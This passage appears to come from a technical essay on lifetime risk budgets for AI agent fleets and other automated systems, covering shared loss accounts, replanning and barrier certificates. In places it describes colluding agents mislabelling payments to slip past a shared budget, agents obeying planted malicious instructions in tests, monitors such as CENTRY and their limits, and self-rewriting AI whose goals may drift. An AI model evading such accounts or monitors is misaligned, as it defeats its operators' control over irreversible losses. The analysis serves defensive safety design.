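The more of the risk the copies share, the less likely it is that anything goes wrong, and the worse it is when something does. The chance of at least one failure is never higher than under independence as long as a clean record for some copies never makes the next copy more likely to fail. (The earlier example of a system that is certain to fail on one day of the year breaks this condition.)

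Running several different models instead of one makes a failure more likely but limits how many copies fail together. If each model has a 0.1% chance of a fatal flaw, ten models of 100 copies each have about a 1% chance of at least one failure, compared with 0.1% for 1,000 copies of a single model. If one copy's failure would cause the whole loss, as with the release of a pathogen, the single model is safer. If society can recover from 100 failures but not from 1,000, the ten models are probably the better choice.

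A common cause such as a faulty update can also raise each copy's probability of failure, which increases the average number of failures as well as the number that happen together.

### A shared account for irreversible losses

Agents can also exceed a total budget when each one acts sensibly and stays within its own limit. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulates this with a company that uses 50 AI agents to buy supplies. Each agent handles one product line and may place orders of up to $50,000, with a limit on how often it orders. The company can tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable losses in a trading day.

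On an ordinary day the agents order at different times and the total stays well within the limit. The simulation then adds an alert about a supplier's prices that makes an immediate purchase look sensible to every agent. For 50 of the day's 1,000 time steps, each agent's chance of proposing an order rises from 0.05% to 5% per step. On average, the company can recover 75% of what it spends, for example by cancelling or reselling.

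In one version of the simulation, a program checks each order only against that agent's own limits. It approves every order, and the company exceeds its total limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. When the total limit is held at $250,000, ten agents stay within it, but 200 agents reach 9.7 times the limit and 1,000 reach 48 times.

The other version adds a shared account. Before an order goes out, the software that runs the agents estimates how much money the company could permanently lose on it and reserves that amount. The software refuses the order if the reservation would take the account over $250,000. If the agent cancels the order, that amount becomes available again. The agents cannot set the price of their own actions, and the software charges any action it does not recognise at the highest rate that might apply.

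With this account, the company stayed within its limit in all 300 runs with 50 agents, which puts the chance of exceeding it below about 1.3% at 95% confidence. Total losses averaged only 48% of the limit because the account charges each order at 52% of its value, enough to cover the loss in 95% of cases, while the average loss per order is 25%. The company also stayed within its limit at every other fleet size tested.

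The budget mainly restricts orders placed during the rush. All routine orders placed before the alert went through, but only 14% of rush orders did, and afterwards even routine orders had to wait for a new budget. Doubling the budget to $500,000 let more orders through, but actual losses then exceeded the company's $250,000 tolerance in a third of runs.

A simpler safeguard would be to stop all the agents once losses reach $250,000. Mohammadi tested this too. When the software received every loss immediately, the company ended only 3% over its limit. With a delay of 50 time steps, as long as the whole rush, it ended at 2.2 times the limit. Such a switch reacts to losses that have already happened, so it can't stop orders that go out before it trips, and it would not protect against a failure that is irreversible the first time.

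Whether the company stays within its limit then depends on how much the software deducts from the budget for each action. When the software deducted half the correct amount, the company exceeded its limit in 32% of runs, and nothing in the account showed a problem. When it deducted four times too much, the agents could carry out only 5% of the business they proposed, but an operator would notice that. When colluding agents passed off final payments as refundable, the company exceeded its limit in 77% of runs.

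A shared cause can also make the prices wrong. Mohammadi ran a version in which the rush lowered the recoverable share of each order from 75% to 25%, as might happen if every buyer tried to resell at once. The average loss was 75% of an order's value, so each dollar charged to the account represented about $1.44 of expected loss. The company exceeded its limit in 59% of runs. Raising prices during the rush helped only if the software detected the change almost immediately. With a delay of five time steps, 39% of runs still exceeded the limit, and with a delay of ten, raising prices made no difference.

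The simulation assumes that agents react alike to the same event. To see whether real agents do, Mohammadi examined 38,452 recorded runs from two public tests of AI agents. In one, the testers had planted malicious instructions in documents the agents would read. On average, 84% of the runs that met a given instruction took the same outside action in response, even though the agents were working on different tasks. This shows that agents in a fleet can fail together without communicating, but not how often they would do so in ordinary use, because the tests were built to provoke that behaviour.

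This kind of account would need a different way of charging to handle rare catastrophes. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of costing $10 million and no other cost. The loss is zero in more than 95% of cases, so the charge is zero. An agent could take 100 such actions without using any of the budget, and if they were independent, the chance of at least one $10 million loss would be 63%. Mohammadi acknowledges other measures of risk. One of these, expected shortfall, averages the losses in the worst 5% of cases and would charge $2 million for each action.

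For an irreversible failure, it is simpler to deduct each action's probability of failure from the budget. With a yearly budget of 1%, an action with at most a one-in-a-million chance of failure would use a ten-thousandth of the budget. The 1% limit would hold even if the failures had a common cause, provided that each deduction was a true upper limit on the probability of failure given what had happened before the action. The developer would still need a way to establish these upper limits, and the fleet's average allowance of 2.7 × 10^-12 per action is far below anything that testing alone can establish.

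### Equal shares or a common pool

A fleet operator who has set a total risk budget can give each copy a fixed share or let all the copies draw from it freely. Fixed shares need no communication between copies, and they limit the damage if one copy misbehaves, since it can use only its own share. But if 900 of the 1,000 copies do paperwork that carries almost no risk, about 90% of the budget goes unused while the other 100 copies run out.

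A common pool avoids this waste but lets one group of agents use up everyone's budget. In Mohammadi's simulation, a badly behaved group cut the work its neighbours could do to 48% of normal. Limiting that group to 60% of the budget raised that figure to 89%, and the company's overall limit still held. A cap of 5% for each agent also reduced the amount attackers could move through the account from $459,000 to $200,000.

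Keeping the accounts takes little computation by comparison. In a test, the software handled a few hundred thousand reservations a second on one computer, while the fleet in the running example takes only about 116 actions a second. The test kept everything in memory, though. A real account would have to survive crashes, and if it ran on several computers, those computers would have to coordinate before approving an action. Otherwise two copies could use the same part of the budget.

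In *Insuring Every Action*, Chen (2026) starts from the single action instead of the fleet. A program sorts each action that an agent proposes into one of seven classes, from reading data to making commitments to outsiders. It then compares the action with a fixed, safer alternative, such as recording a proposed database table deletion without carrying it out, or drafting a large payment for a person to approve. The program charges a toll for the action's extra risk. The action goes ahead only if the toll fits within a reserve of capital that shrinks as the agent spends it. Otherwise the agent must take the safer alternative or ask a person.

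Chen found that the reserve needed to let agents take half of their consequential actions varied by a factor of 22 across four kinds of work. In a live test with three language models and a real database, a small reserve prevented losses with all three. After the program rejected an action, some models proposed more further actions than others, so the same task could require a larger reserve with one model than with another.

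Chen's reserve covers only the actions inside one boundary, such as a single task. If 1,000 agents each have their own boundary and a $1,000 reserve, together they can put $1 million at risk, even if every toll is correct. Mohammadi's account would include this combined risk, but it needs a good price for each action, which Chen works out in more detail. An operator could use both by charging Chen's tolls to a shared account.

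### What should happen when the budget runs out?

A strict risk budget will sometimes force a shutdown of AI agents, which can be more dangerous than letting them continue. Suppose agents running a chemical plant have a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a fatal accident each month, and human operators would have a one-in-1,000 chance. If a regulator gives the agents a total budget of one in 1,000, they use it up in ten months. The plant then goes back to human operators, who are ten times as likely to cause a fatal accident in the following month.

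One reply is that the budget should count only the risk that the agents add compared with the alternative. Since they are safer than the human operators, they would use none of the budget. Chen's tolls follow the same principle, and Koessler and colleagues prefer limits on added risk wherever AI makes an existing danger worse. But this gives a lot of power to whoever chooses the alternative. A developer could compare its agents with unusually careless workers, or with a competitor's reckless system. Koessler and colleagues worry that if companies include the risk they expect from rivals in the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

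A critic could also object to counting the risk from past months at all. The ten months went by without an accident, and if the plant has not changed, the eleventh month is exactly as safe as the first, so it seems odd to forbid now what was acceptable then. The usual answer is that an operator who reasons like this every month has no cap on total risk, and at a constant one in 10,000 a month, an accident is eventually certain.

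Both points are correct, and which should take priority depends on why the total was set. A total makes sense for a project with an end, such as the search for life on Mars, because the benefit is also limited. It also makes sense if the harm is so bad that no number of good months could make up for it. But a chemical plant produces something useful every month, and if one month's output justifies one month's risk, the regulator should have limited the risk per month rather than the total.

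A less drastic response to an empty budget is to ask a person. In Mohammadi's scheme, someone with authority can approve further actions, and the software records the extra risk in a separate account so that it doesn't look like unused budget. With up to 50 approvals in each budget period, 93% of the work proposed after the rush could go ahead, adding another $75,000 of exposure. Koessler and colleagues likewise suggest that crossing a threshold could oblige a company to tell its board or a regulator, who might have the power to stop it. This only works if the people in charge sometimes refuse, since otherwise the budget is just a record of how much risk the company took.

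An operator may also have a good reason to change the total. Levinthal, Lederberg and Sagan, in *Relationship of Planetary Quarantine to Biological Search Strategy*, pointed out that the Mars standards assumed up to 60 missions might be necessary, and that later observations, including those of the Mariner IV probe, had narrowed the uncertainty about several quantities in the calculation. They expected quarantine standards and exploration plans to keep changing together. However, an operator who has just used up its budget has a motive to find the old limit too strict. Sagan and colleagues sensibly held that anyone who wants to relax a standard must carry the burden of proof.

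The objection takes another form when several parties share one budget. *Planetary Contamination II*, which compares Soviet and American practice, argued that it would be illogical for the United States to apply much stricter rules than the Soviet Union. Doing so would make American missions much more expensive without significantly reducing the chance of contaminating Mars. An AI company with a careless rival could make the same argument against adopting much stricter rules than that rival.

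One country's precautions can keep most of their value even when another country's missions are much riskier. Suppose Soviet missions had a 10% chance of contaminating Mars, and the United States could cut the risk from its own missions from 0.1% to 0.01%. If the two risks are independent, the total falls from 10.09% to 10.009%, a reduction of 0.081 percentage points. The reduction would have been 0.09 points if the Soviet missions had posed no risk, so the American precautions keep nine tenths of their value. They would become pointless only if contamination by others were almost certain or had already happened.

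## How can a lifetime risk budget be divided over time?

An operator with a lifetime risk budget has to decide how much of it each action, day or year may use. By the union bound, the total risk stays within the budget as long as the shares sum to no more than the budget. But some divisions stop a system within minutes, others waste most of the budget, and some ways of replanning exceed it without anyone noticing.

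### Fixed schedules

The simplest schedule divides the budget δ equally among T steps, so each step gets δ/T. For the fleet in our running example and a yearly budget of 1%, that is again 2.7 × 10^-12 per action. The operator has to know the end date in advance to use this schedule. If the fleet runs for a second year with the same allowance per action, the limit on its total risk doubles to 2%.

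If a deployment has no planned end, the shares must shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. One choice is to allow 6δ/(π²t²) at step t. These shares add up to exactly δ, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ... = π²/6. Another is to allow half the budget in the first year, a quarter in the second, an eighth in the third and so on, dividing each year's share equally among its steps.

The table compares the allowances per action for a budget of 1%.

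| Schedule | First action | Millionth action | End of year 1 | End of year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares over one year | 2.7 × 10^-12 | 2.7 × 10^-12 | 2.7 × 10^-12 | none |
| Halved every year | 1.4 × 10^-12 | 1.4 × 10^-12 | 1.4 × 10^-12 | 2.7 × 10^-15 |
| 1/t², counting actions | 0.6% | 6 × 10^-15 | 5 × 10^-22 | 5 × 10^-24 |
| 1/t², counting years | 1.7 × 10^-12 | 1.7 × 10^-12 | 1.7 × 10^-12 | 1.7 × 10^-14 |

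The 1/t² schedule is almost useless for a fleet this busy if t counts actions. More than 99% of the budget goes to the first 100 actions, which take less than a second. The first action alone is allowed a 0.6% chance of catastrophe, far more than it needs. By the millionth action, less than two and a half hours in, the allowance is about 450 times smaller than an equal share. The formula works much better if t counts years, and from the sixth year onwards it allows more risk than yearly halving.

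Every schedule without an end eventually requires a safer system or less work from the same one. Suppose the fleet's hazard stays at 10^-12 per action. The 1/t² schedule that counts actions would stop the fleet after about 78,000 actions, or 11 minutes, when the fleet had used less than a hundred-thousandth of the budget. Yearly halving would let the fleet run for the whole first year, but the second year's share is 0.25% and a full year of work uses 0.365%, so the operator would have to cut the number of actions by almost a third.

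At a hazard of 10^-12 per action, a 1% risk budget allows 10 billion actions, however they are spread over time. An operator who ignored schedules and deducted 10^-12 from the budget for each action could run the fleet at full speed for 2.7 years. No schedule can get more work out of the same system.

Making the system safer every year would avoid the limit, but the operator would also have to show that it was safer. By the tenth year of halving, the allowance is 2.7 × 10^-15 per action. Under the rule of three, confirming a rate that low would take about 300,000 years of failure-free use by the fleet.

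### Spending risk where it saves most

Fixed schedules don't account for the value of each action. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) explains the alternative with a racing car. The driver wants to finish as quickly as possible while keeping the chance of hitting a wall below 0.1%. Because the car never goes exactly where it is steered, the driver keeps a safety margin from the walls. A uniform margin would satisfy the limit, but a good driver leaves a narrow margin at the corner, where cutting in shortens the route, and a wide one along the straights, where driving close to the wall gains nothing.

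This works because risk falls quickly as the margin widens. Suppose the track has ten sections and the car's sideways error follows a bell curve. If each section gets an equal 0.01% share of the risk, the driver needs a margin of 3.7 standard deviations in every section. If the corner gets 0.09% and the other nine sections split the remaining 0.01%, the margin at the corner shrinks to 3.1 standard deviations and the margin in the others grows to only 4.2. Moving about half a standard deviation further from the wall on each straight cuts the risk there to a ninth of what it was.

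Ono and Williams published a method for finding such divisions in 2008, called iterative risk allocation. Pilipovsky and Tsiotras (2020), in *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation*, use it in this form:

1. Give every constraint at every step an equal share of the budget.
2. Find the cheapest plan that respects those shares.
3. Calculate how much risk the plan actually runs at each point. Some shares will be fully used and others not.
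4. Shrink each unused share part of the way towards the risk actually run there.
5. Divide the freed risk equally among the points that had used their whole share.
6. Repeat until the cost stops falling.

Suppose a risk budget of 1% is split evenly over four steps, giving each 0.25%. The best plan under this split uses the full share at each of the first two steps, but only 0.05% at the third and 0.01% at the fourth. The planner lowers the last two shares halfway to the amounts used, to 0.15% and 0.13%, which frees 0.22%. It divides this equally between the first two steps, raising their shares to 0.36% each, and then looks for a better plan. The result cannot be worse than the old plan, because the old plan still satisfies the new shares.

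Pilipovsky and Tsiotras tried this on a simulated docking, in which a 300 kg spacecraft had to stay within another's line of sight during a one-minute approach. The risk budget for leaving the line of sight was 3%. They put the true risk at 1.23% with equal shares and 2.998% with iterative allocation.

Optimised allocation therefore doesn't make a system safer. It more than doubled the risk of this docking, to just under the limit, and Pilipovsky and Tsiotras report that the cost fell only slightly. An operator who treats the budget as a generous upper limit, rather than a level of risk worth accepting, might reasonably prefer to leave some of it unused.

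The method also requires a curve showing how risk changes with each share. For a spacecraft, engineers can calculate this curve from the size of the disturbances. Nobody has a comparable curve for an AI agent, showing, for example, how much the risk changes if the agent takes twice as long to check a payment before sending it.

### How much of the budget does the union bound waste?

Adding up the risks of separate steps can overstate the total risk. Ono and colleagues work out the extremes. If no run can fail at more than one step, the sum is exact. If a run that fails at one of N steps always fails at all of them, the true risk is only 1/N of the sum, so a budget of 1% over 1,000 steps would hold the system to a true risk of 0.001%. If failures are independent, the true risk under the same budget is a little over 0.99%, so almost none of the budget goes unused.

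Ono and colleagues think most practical problems are close to the favourable extreme, since a vehicle that hits one obstacle doesn't usually hit another. Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, are less optimistic. To make a mission of N steps safe with probability S, equal shares require each step to be safe with probability at least

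(N − 1)/N + S/N.

With an equal split, a 99% chance of safety over 1,000 steps becomes 99.999% per step. Wang and Gros object that this makes planners very cautious on long missions because it ignores that failures at neighbouring steps tend to occur together. A vehicle that has strayed over a boundary is probably still over it a second later, and adding up the risks of each step counts both moments.

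For irreversible failures, the operator can avoid this double counting by subtracting each step's hazard from the budget, because a deployment can have only one first failure. If the hazards add up to 1% along every possible course of the deployment, the lifetime failure probability is between 0.99% and 1%, however strongly the steps influence one another. Most of the wasted budget then comes from having to subtract a cautious upper limit because the operator doesn't know the hazards.

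Marques Barbosa and Löfberg (2026), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, try to improve the division while the system is running. A plan must set both how to share out the risk and how strongly to correct when a disturbance pushes the system off course. Iterative methods hold one of these choices fixed while they improve the other, and Marques Barbosa and Löfberg argue that such methods may never settle on even a locally best combination.

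One method is to prepare a set of possible correction rules in advance. Each time the system replans, an optimiser picks a rule and divides the risk in a single calculation, using approximations that ordinary optimisation software can handle. This lets the division of risk change with conditions. However, the method assumes disturbances that follow a bell curve with known statistics. Its risk limit also covers only the period that each plan looks ahead, and the system soon makes another plan with its own limit.

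### How replanning can overspend the budget

Planning a whole deployment in advance is usually impossible, so many automated systems plan a few steps ahead, take the first step, observe again and replan. Engineers call this receding horizon control. It seems natural to give each plan a share of the total risk budget proportional to its length. If the budget is α for T steps and each plan covers N steps, each plan is allowed a risk of up to αN/T.

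Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021) proved in *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* that this can use N times the intended total. A plan may assign its whole allowance of αN/T to its first step and no risk to later steps. The system takes that first step, then replaces the rest of the plan with a new one that has a full allowance. If this happens at all T steps, the risks add up to αN.

Their example is a racetrack with two sharp curves, on which the car may have at most a 10% chance of crashing. Taking the first curve at 100 mph brings a 10% risk, as does taking the second at 90 mph. Either curve is safe at 70 mph. The planner looks two curves ahead, so its allowance is the full 10%. Its first plan is to take the first curve at 100 mph and the second at 70. If the car survives the first curve, the planner has a new allowance of 10% and speeds up to 90 mph for the second. The chance of a crash is

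0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%.

Each plan stayed within the limit, but the total risk across the sequence of plans was almost twice the limit. Longer plans can exceed the limit by much more. An AI agent with a yearly budget of 1% that plans 100 actions ahead could take risks that add up to 100%, which means a 63% chance of failure if the actions are independent.

This is a worst case. When Huang and colleagues ran such a planner through 1,000 simulated encounters with a turning vehicle, it crashed in about 0.1% of them, well below the 1% limit. Each encounter contained only one dangerous moment, so the planner had no second chance to use its risk allowance.

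*Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022) notes that some researchers use "joint chance constraint" for a limit on the probability that anything goes wrong at one step, while others use it for a limit on that probability over the whole mission. This ambiguity makes it easy to miss that a developer could satisfy the first kind of constraint at every step and still have no useful limit on the total risk.

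### A planner that keeps accounts

Huang and colleagues address this problem by carrying one risk budget from plan to plan. The budget starts at a fixed amount, and the designer may add a small allowance at each step. Before acting, the planner looks for a plan whose risks fit within the remaining budget. It takes the first action of that plan and deducts both the chance that the action causes a collision and the chance of a collision if the vehicle then has to make an emergency stop. If no plan fits the budget, the vehicle stops and waits. The rules count a stationary vehicle as safe.

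The planner subtracts the risk of a stop from its budget in advance because stopping can itself be dangerous. If it used its whole budget while moving at full speed, none would be left for braking. Reserving risk for the stop limits the planner to situations it can leave without exceeding its budget.

On the racetrack, a car with this planner could take the first curve at 100 mph, but that would use up its risk budget. It would then have to take the second at 70 (assuming that stopping carries no risk), which keeps the total risk at 10%.

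Huang and colleagues proved that the collision risk over T steps never exceeds the starting budget plus the allowances added along the way, provided that the vehicle starts in a situation where at least one plan's risk fits within the budget. If no allowance is added, the starting budget caps the risk for the whole task. If the designer adds one in a million at every step, the cap rises to 100% after a million steps.

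In the simulated encounters, the account-keeping planner crashed in 1.0% of trials, which was its limit, and a planner that made optimistic guesses about future observations crashed in 1.5%. With three vehicles and a limit of one in a million, the account-keeping planner had a 9.6% lower driving cost than the planner that renews its allowance. Neither of these two crashed in 1,000 trials, but by the rule of three, that shows only that their crash rates are below about 0.3%.

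The proof also assumes correct predictions of how other vehicles move, which Huang and colleagues expect to be validated separately. *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, published a year later, says that, to its authors' knowledge, no replanning method of this general type rigorously guarantees a risk limit for a whole mission. Huang and colleagues' theorem appears to provide such a guarantee, at least for machines that can make themselves safe by stopping.

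Many AI agents cannot safely stop partway through a task. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's customer records to a new database may leave both copies unusable. Under Huang and colleagues' rule, the agent would have to deduct the risk of such an interruption from its risk budget before starting the move. If the remaining budget were too small to cover that risk, the agent would have to leave the old database alone.

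### Can an operator spend the same risk twice?

The planner that renews its allowance stops counting a risk once it has passed without an accident. It is like a driver who takes a curve at 100 mph, with a 10% chance of crashing, and stops counting that 10% after getting through safely. If the track had ten such curves, the chance of a crash over the whole track would be 65%, although the driver would never face more than 10% at a time.

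A very small refund is legitimate. Suppose an operator has a 10% budget for two periods and runs a 5% risk in the first. The second period's risk matters only if the system survives the first, which happens 95% of the time. If h is the risk already run and the system has survived it, the operator may now spend

(δ − h)/(1 − h),

which here comes to 5.26%. The table compares this with the alternatives.

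| Rule after a safe first period | Risk allowed in the second | Total, judged from the start |
|---|---|---|
| No refund | 5% | 9.75% |
| Correction for having survived | 5.26% | 10% |
| Full refund | 10% | 14.5% |

With a budget of 1%, half of it already spent, the correction raises the remaining 0.5% to only 0.5025%. An operator can ignore it.

A system can exceed its risk budget by taking extra risks whenever conditions turn out safer than expected. Suppose a delivery robot with a 1% budget has to cross a road. Half the time traffic is heavy and crossing carries a 2% risk, and half the time the road is empty and crossing is safe. Before the robot knows which it will face, its risk is 1%. If it takes another 1% risk elsewhere whenever the road is empty, its total risk rises to 1.5%. The budget seems unused on those days, but the original 1% already averaged the safe crossings with the dangerous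 ones.

Wang and Gros give a rule for replanning that avoids this mistake. They show that the chance of completing the rest of a mission safely changes with events but stays the same on average, if missions that have already failed count as zero. A new plan must therefore be at least as safe as the old plan would be from the current situation. On the empty road, the old plan carries no risk, so the new one must carry none either. In heavy traffic, the old plan carries a 2% risk, so the new one may carry up to 2%.

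The rule can allow some slack by requiring each new plan to keep at least a fixed fraction of the old plan's chance of success. These fractions multiply with each replan. A mission that starts with a 99.5% chance of success and replans 1,000 times can lose 0.0005% of its current chance each time and still finish with 99%.

Huang and colleagues' accounts are stricter. They cap the risk along every possible course of events, so a robot with a 1% budget could never cross in heavy traffic. In return, the operator doesn't need to know how often traffic is heavy.

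Their planner cannot safely reclaim the risk it budgeted for emergency stops that it never made. It usually has to stop when traffic is worse than expected, and a stop is then more dangerous than the average it budgeted for. As with the robot, the unused allowance helps to cover this extra risk.

An operator can safely credit the budget with the risk reserved for a cancelled action, as in Mohammadi's shared account, or carry an unused share forward to a later year. A long safe record can also lower the estimated risk of later actions, because it makes a hidden flaw less likely, but it doesn't restore the budget that earlier actions used.

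### Equal shares in a monitor for AI systems

*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) applies equal shares to the monitoring of deployed AI systems. It proposes a program that tracks an AI system's inputs and actions, estimates the risk from its data, hardware and model, and intervenes when a risk looks too high. The program might block a dataset, reduce computing power or switch to a safer model. Each of the three components has its own risk limit.

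The operator chooses a probability δ that any component may exceed its limit during the next T steps. With no reason to favour one component or step, CENTRY gives each combination a share of

δ/(3T).

If the lifetime risk budget δ is 1% and is divided equally among three components over 1,000 steps, each component may have at most a 3.3-in-a-million chance of exceeding its limit at each step. By the union bound, the chance that all three stay within their limits throughout is then at least 99%.

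This guarantee rests on two assumptions. First, CENTRY must not underestimate these probabilities by more than a known amount. The operator subtracts that amount from each share, so in this example it has to be smaller than 3.3 in a million. For the fleet's full year of actions, it would have to be below about 10^-12. It is hard to see how anyone could establish such accuracy, because CENTRY can only infer the components' risks from behaviour. Second, there must always be an intervention that lowers the estimates far enough. Banerjee and Raju say that operators would have to check both assumptions for each system.

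Even then, the guarantee covers only the next T steps, and this period moves forward with time, so the guarantee does not set a lifetime budget. Equal shares prevent the worst form of the replanning error, because no plan can put its whole allowance on its first step. The chance that some component exceeds its limit is at most δ/T at each step, but this adds up, and with δ at 1% the bound reaches 100% after 100 periods. With unequal shares, which CENTRY's more general theorem allows, a monitor that kept renewing its allowance could exceed its budget just as the racing car did.

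The 1% is also the probability of exceeding a limit, not of causing harm. Banerjee and Raju define risk as the expected amount of harm, so a component exceeds its limit when its expected harm is too high, whether or not any harm occurs. A system could therefore cause a disaster while staying within all three limits. To cap the lifetime failure probability, an operator would also have to add up the remaining risk of failure while every component is within its limit.

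## Can a proof bound the risk over an unlimited future?

An AI that rewrites its own code is harder to make safe than one that stays the same. A bad rewrite affects every later action, and if it changes the AI's goals, the new version may have no reason to undo the rewrite.

If an AI rewrites itself a billion times, with an independent one-in-a-billion chance each time of corrupting its goals, the chance that its goals survive is about 37%. To hold the total risk to 1%, each rewrite would need a failure probability of at most one in 100 billion. By the rule of three, confirming this would take 300 billion trials without a failure, and the tester would have to start again after every rewrite. Some researchers concluded that such an AI should change its code only when it can prove that the change is safe.

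### Proofs for an AI that rewrites itself

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made an early case for using proof to bound long-run risk in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008). He compared the problem to chip design. Nobody can patch a chip with 155 million transistors after it leaves the factory, so engineers prove the design correct, with people guiding the proof and a computer checking it. A checked proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as one of ten steps. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might similarly keep its goals stable while rewriting its own code a large number of times.

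A proof doesn't remove all risk, because its axioms may not describe the real machine accurately. But if every rewrite relies on the same axioms, the AI takes that risk once instead of a billion times. As with the hidden flaw in the earlier example, a 1% chance that the axioms are wrong adds at most 1 percentage point to the lifetime failure probability.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Löb's theorem makes this difficult for an agent that acts only on proofs, because it implies that no consistent mathematical system that includes arithmetic can prove, as a general rule, that whatever it proves is true. The agent therefore can't approve a successor just because the successor will act only on proofs in the same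 system. It could approve one that uses a weaker system, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around this obstacle but left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should judge its successors.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) returns to that question. It credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically, and sketches conditions under which idealised agents of this kind keep their properties over time.

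Critics doubted that proofs were necessary. The failure probabilities might shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, or flaws in different rewrites might have a common cause, in which case the formula that assumes independence would overstate the risk. Developers could also allow far fewer than a billion rewrites. With twenty rewrites at a 0.05% risk each, the total risk is at most 1%.

Another reply was that statistics can provide extreme confidence without an extreme number of tests. About 1.2 million independent samples are enough to measure the average of a score between 0 and 1 to within 0.01, with less than a 10^-100 chance of being wrong. This is correct, but only for an average. If a rewritten AI behaves disastrously on one input in a trillion, its average score barely changes, and a million samples will almost certainly miss the problem.

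Current AI systems that rewrite themselves do so without first requiring a proof. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that edit their own code and build on the versions that look most promising on programming benchmarks. Such benchmarks are far too small to reveal very rare failures, and they count unfixed bugs, not corrupted goals.

One critic suggested aiming for a measure of quality that doesn't get worse on average. Suppose an AI has a quality score between 0 and 1, and a catastrophe happens only if the score falls to 0. If no rewrite lowers the score on average, an AI that starts at 0.999 has at most a 0.1% chance of ever reaching 0, however many times it rewrites itself. Individual rewrites can still be risky. Finding such a score is the hard part, but engineers have used the same mathematics to prove that simpler machines will stay safe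 indefinitely.

### Ville's inequality

The gap between that score and 1 is a supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value, given the past, is never above its present value. A gambler's money is also a supermartingale if every game is fair or favours the house.

According to Ville's inequality, if a supermartingale is never negative and starts at b, the probability that it ever reaches 1 is at most b. A gambler who starts with $1, cannot borrow, and never gets odds in her favor therefore has at most a one in 1,000 chance of ever reaching $1,000, no matter how she bets or how long she plays.

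To see why, we can freeze the quantity at its value the first time it reaches 1 or more. It still can't rise on average, so its expected value at any step T is at most b. At step T, it is at least 1 in every run that has reached 1, and at least 0 in every other run. Its expected value is therefore at least the probability of having reached 1 by step T, so that probability is at most b. This is true for every T, and b doesn't depend on T, so the probability of ever reaching 1 is also at most b.

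*Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) stresses that the quantity must never go below zero. A gambler with unlimited credit who keeps betting $1 on a fair coin is certain to be $999 ahead eventually, though she may be deep in debt before then.

### Barrier certificates

A stochastic barrier certificate applies this result to a machine. It is a function B of the machine's state, where the state describes the machine and its surroundings well enough to give the probabilities of what happens next. The function has to meet four conditions:

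- B is never negative.
- B is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- B is at most b in the starting state.
- The expected value of B rises by at most c per step.

The probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is then at most

b + cT.

*Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) states this result as a theorem. It follows from Ville's inequality, applied to B plus c for every remaining step. This total starts at b + cT and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. On average, B rises by at most c per step while the added part falls by c, so the total doesn't rise. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) uses a similar adjustment, with a scaling that changes over time, to bound the chance that a machine leaves a safe region within a fixed number of steps.

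The table shows the bound for b = 0.001, with c at one in a billion and at zero.

| Steps | c = 10^-9 | c = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 10 million (the fleet's first day) | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 million | 10.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 billion | no information | 0.1% |
| No end | no information | 0.1% |

With c at 10^-9, the bound is above 1 after a billion steps, so it is uninformative. To keep the bound within 1% for a year for the fleet in the running example, c would have to be at most 2.5 × 10^-12, nearly the same as the per-action limit from the union bound. So a certificate with c above zero has much the same problem as a per-step bound.

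A slightly stronger condition gives a bound that never exceeds 1. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* also covers systems whose safety margin, here 1 − B, shrinks on average by at most a fixed fraction per step. If the margin starts at 0.999 and that fraction is one in a billion, the chance of failure within a billion steps is at most 63%. The bound still approaches 100% as the deployment gets longer.

*Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025) describes how researchers first used Ville's inequality to build certificates for unlimited time, and how others then let B grow in a controlled way to obtain guarantees for limited periods. Letting B grow makes a certificate easier to find, but the guarantee no longer covers an unlimited future.

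### When can c be zero?

The best possible certificate is the exact probability of ever failing from each state. It equals 1 in unsafe states and, until failure, stays the same on average from one step to the next, so c is zero. But calculating it exactly may require working through every state the system could reach. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) explains that engineers use barrier certificates to avoid this calculation, though the resulting bound may overstate the risk.

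A certificate with c = 0 and b below 1 therefore exists exactly when the lifetime failure probability is below 1. If a fixed minimum hazard makes failure certain, no such certificate exists.

A warehouse robot shows the difference. Suppose it starts 1 mm off its planned path and hits a shelf if it is ever 1,024 mm off. At each step, its error doubles with probability 1/3 and halves with probability 2/3. The expected error after one step is

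(1/3) × 2 + (2/3) × 0.5 = 1 mm,

the same as before, and the same holds in proportion for any other error. Dividing the error by 1,024 mm therefore gives a certificate with c = 0 and b = 1/1,024. The robot has at most a 0.1% chance of ever hitting a shelf, even if it runs forever. (In this example, the bound is exact.)

Now suppose the floor is slightly uneven, so the error never falls below 1 mm. Whenever it is at 1 mm, it doubles with probability 1/3 and otherwise stays the same, so it rises by a third of a millimetre on average. With the same function, c becomes 1/3,072, and the bound reaches 100% after about 3,070 steps. This time the robot is certain to hit a shelf eventually, after 6,108 steps on average. The uneven floor makes only a tiny difference at any one step, but it means the error can always start growing again.

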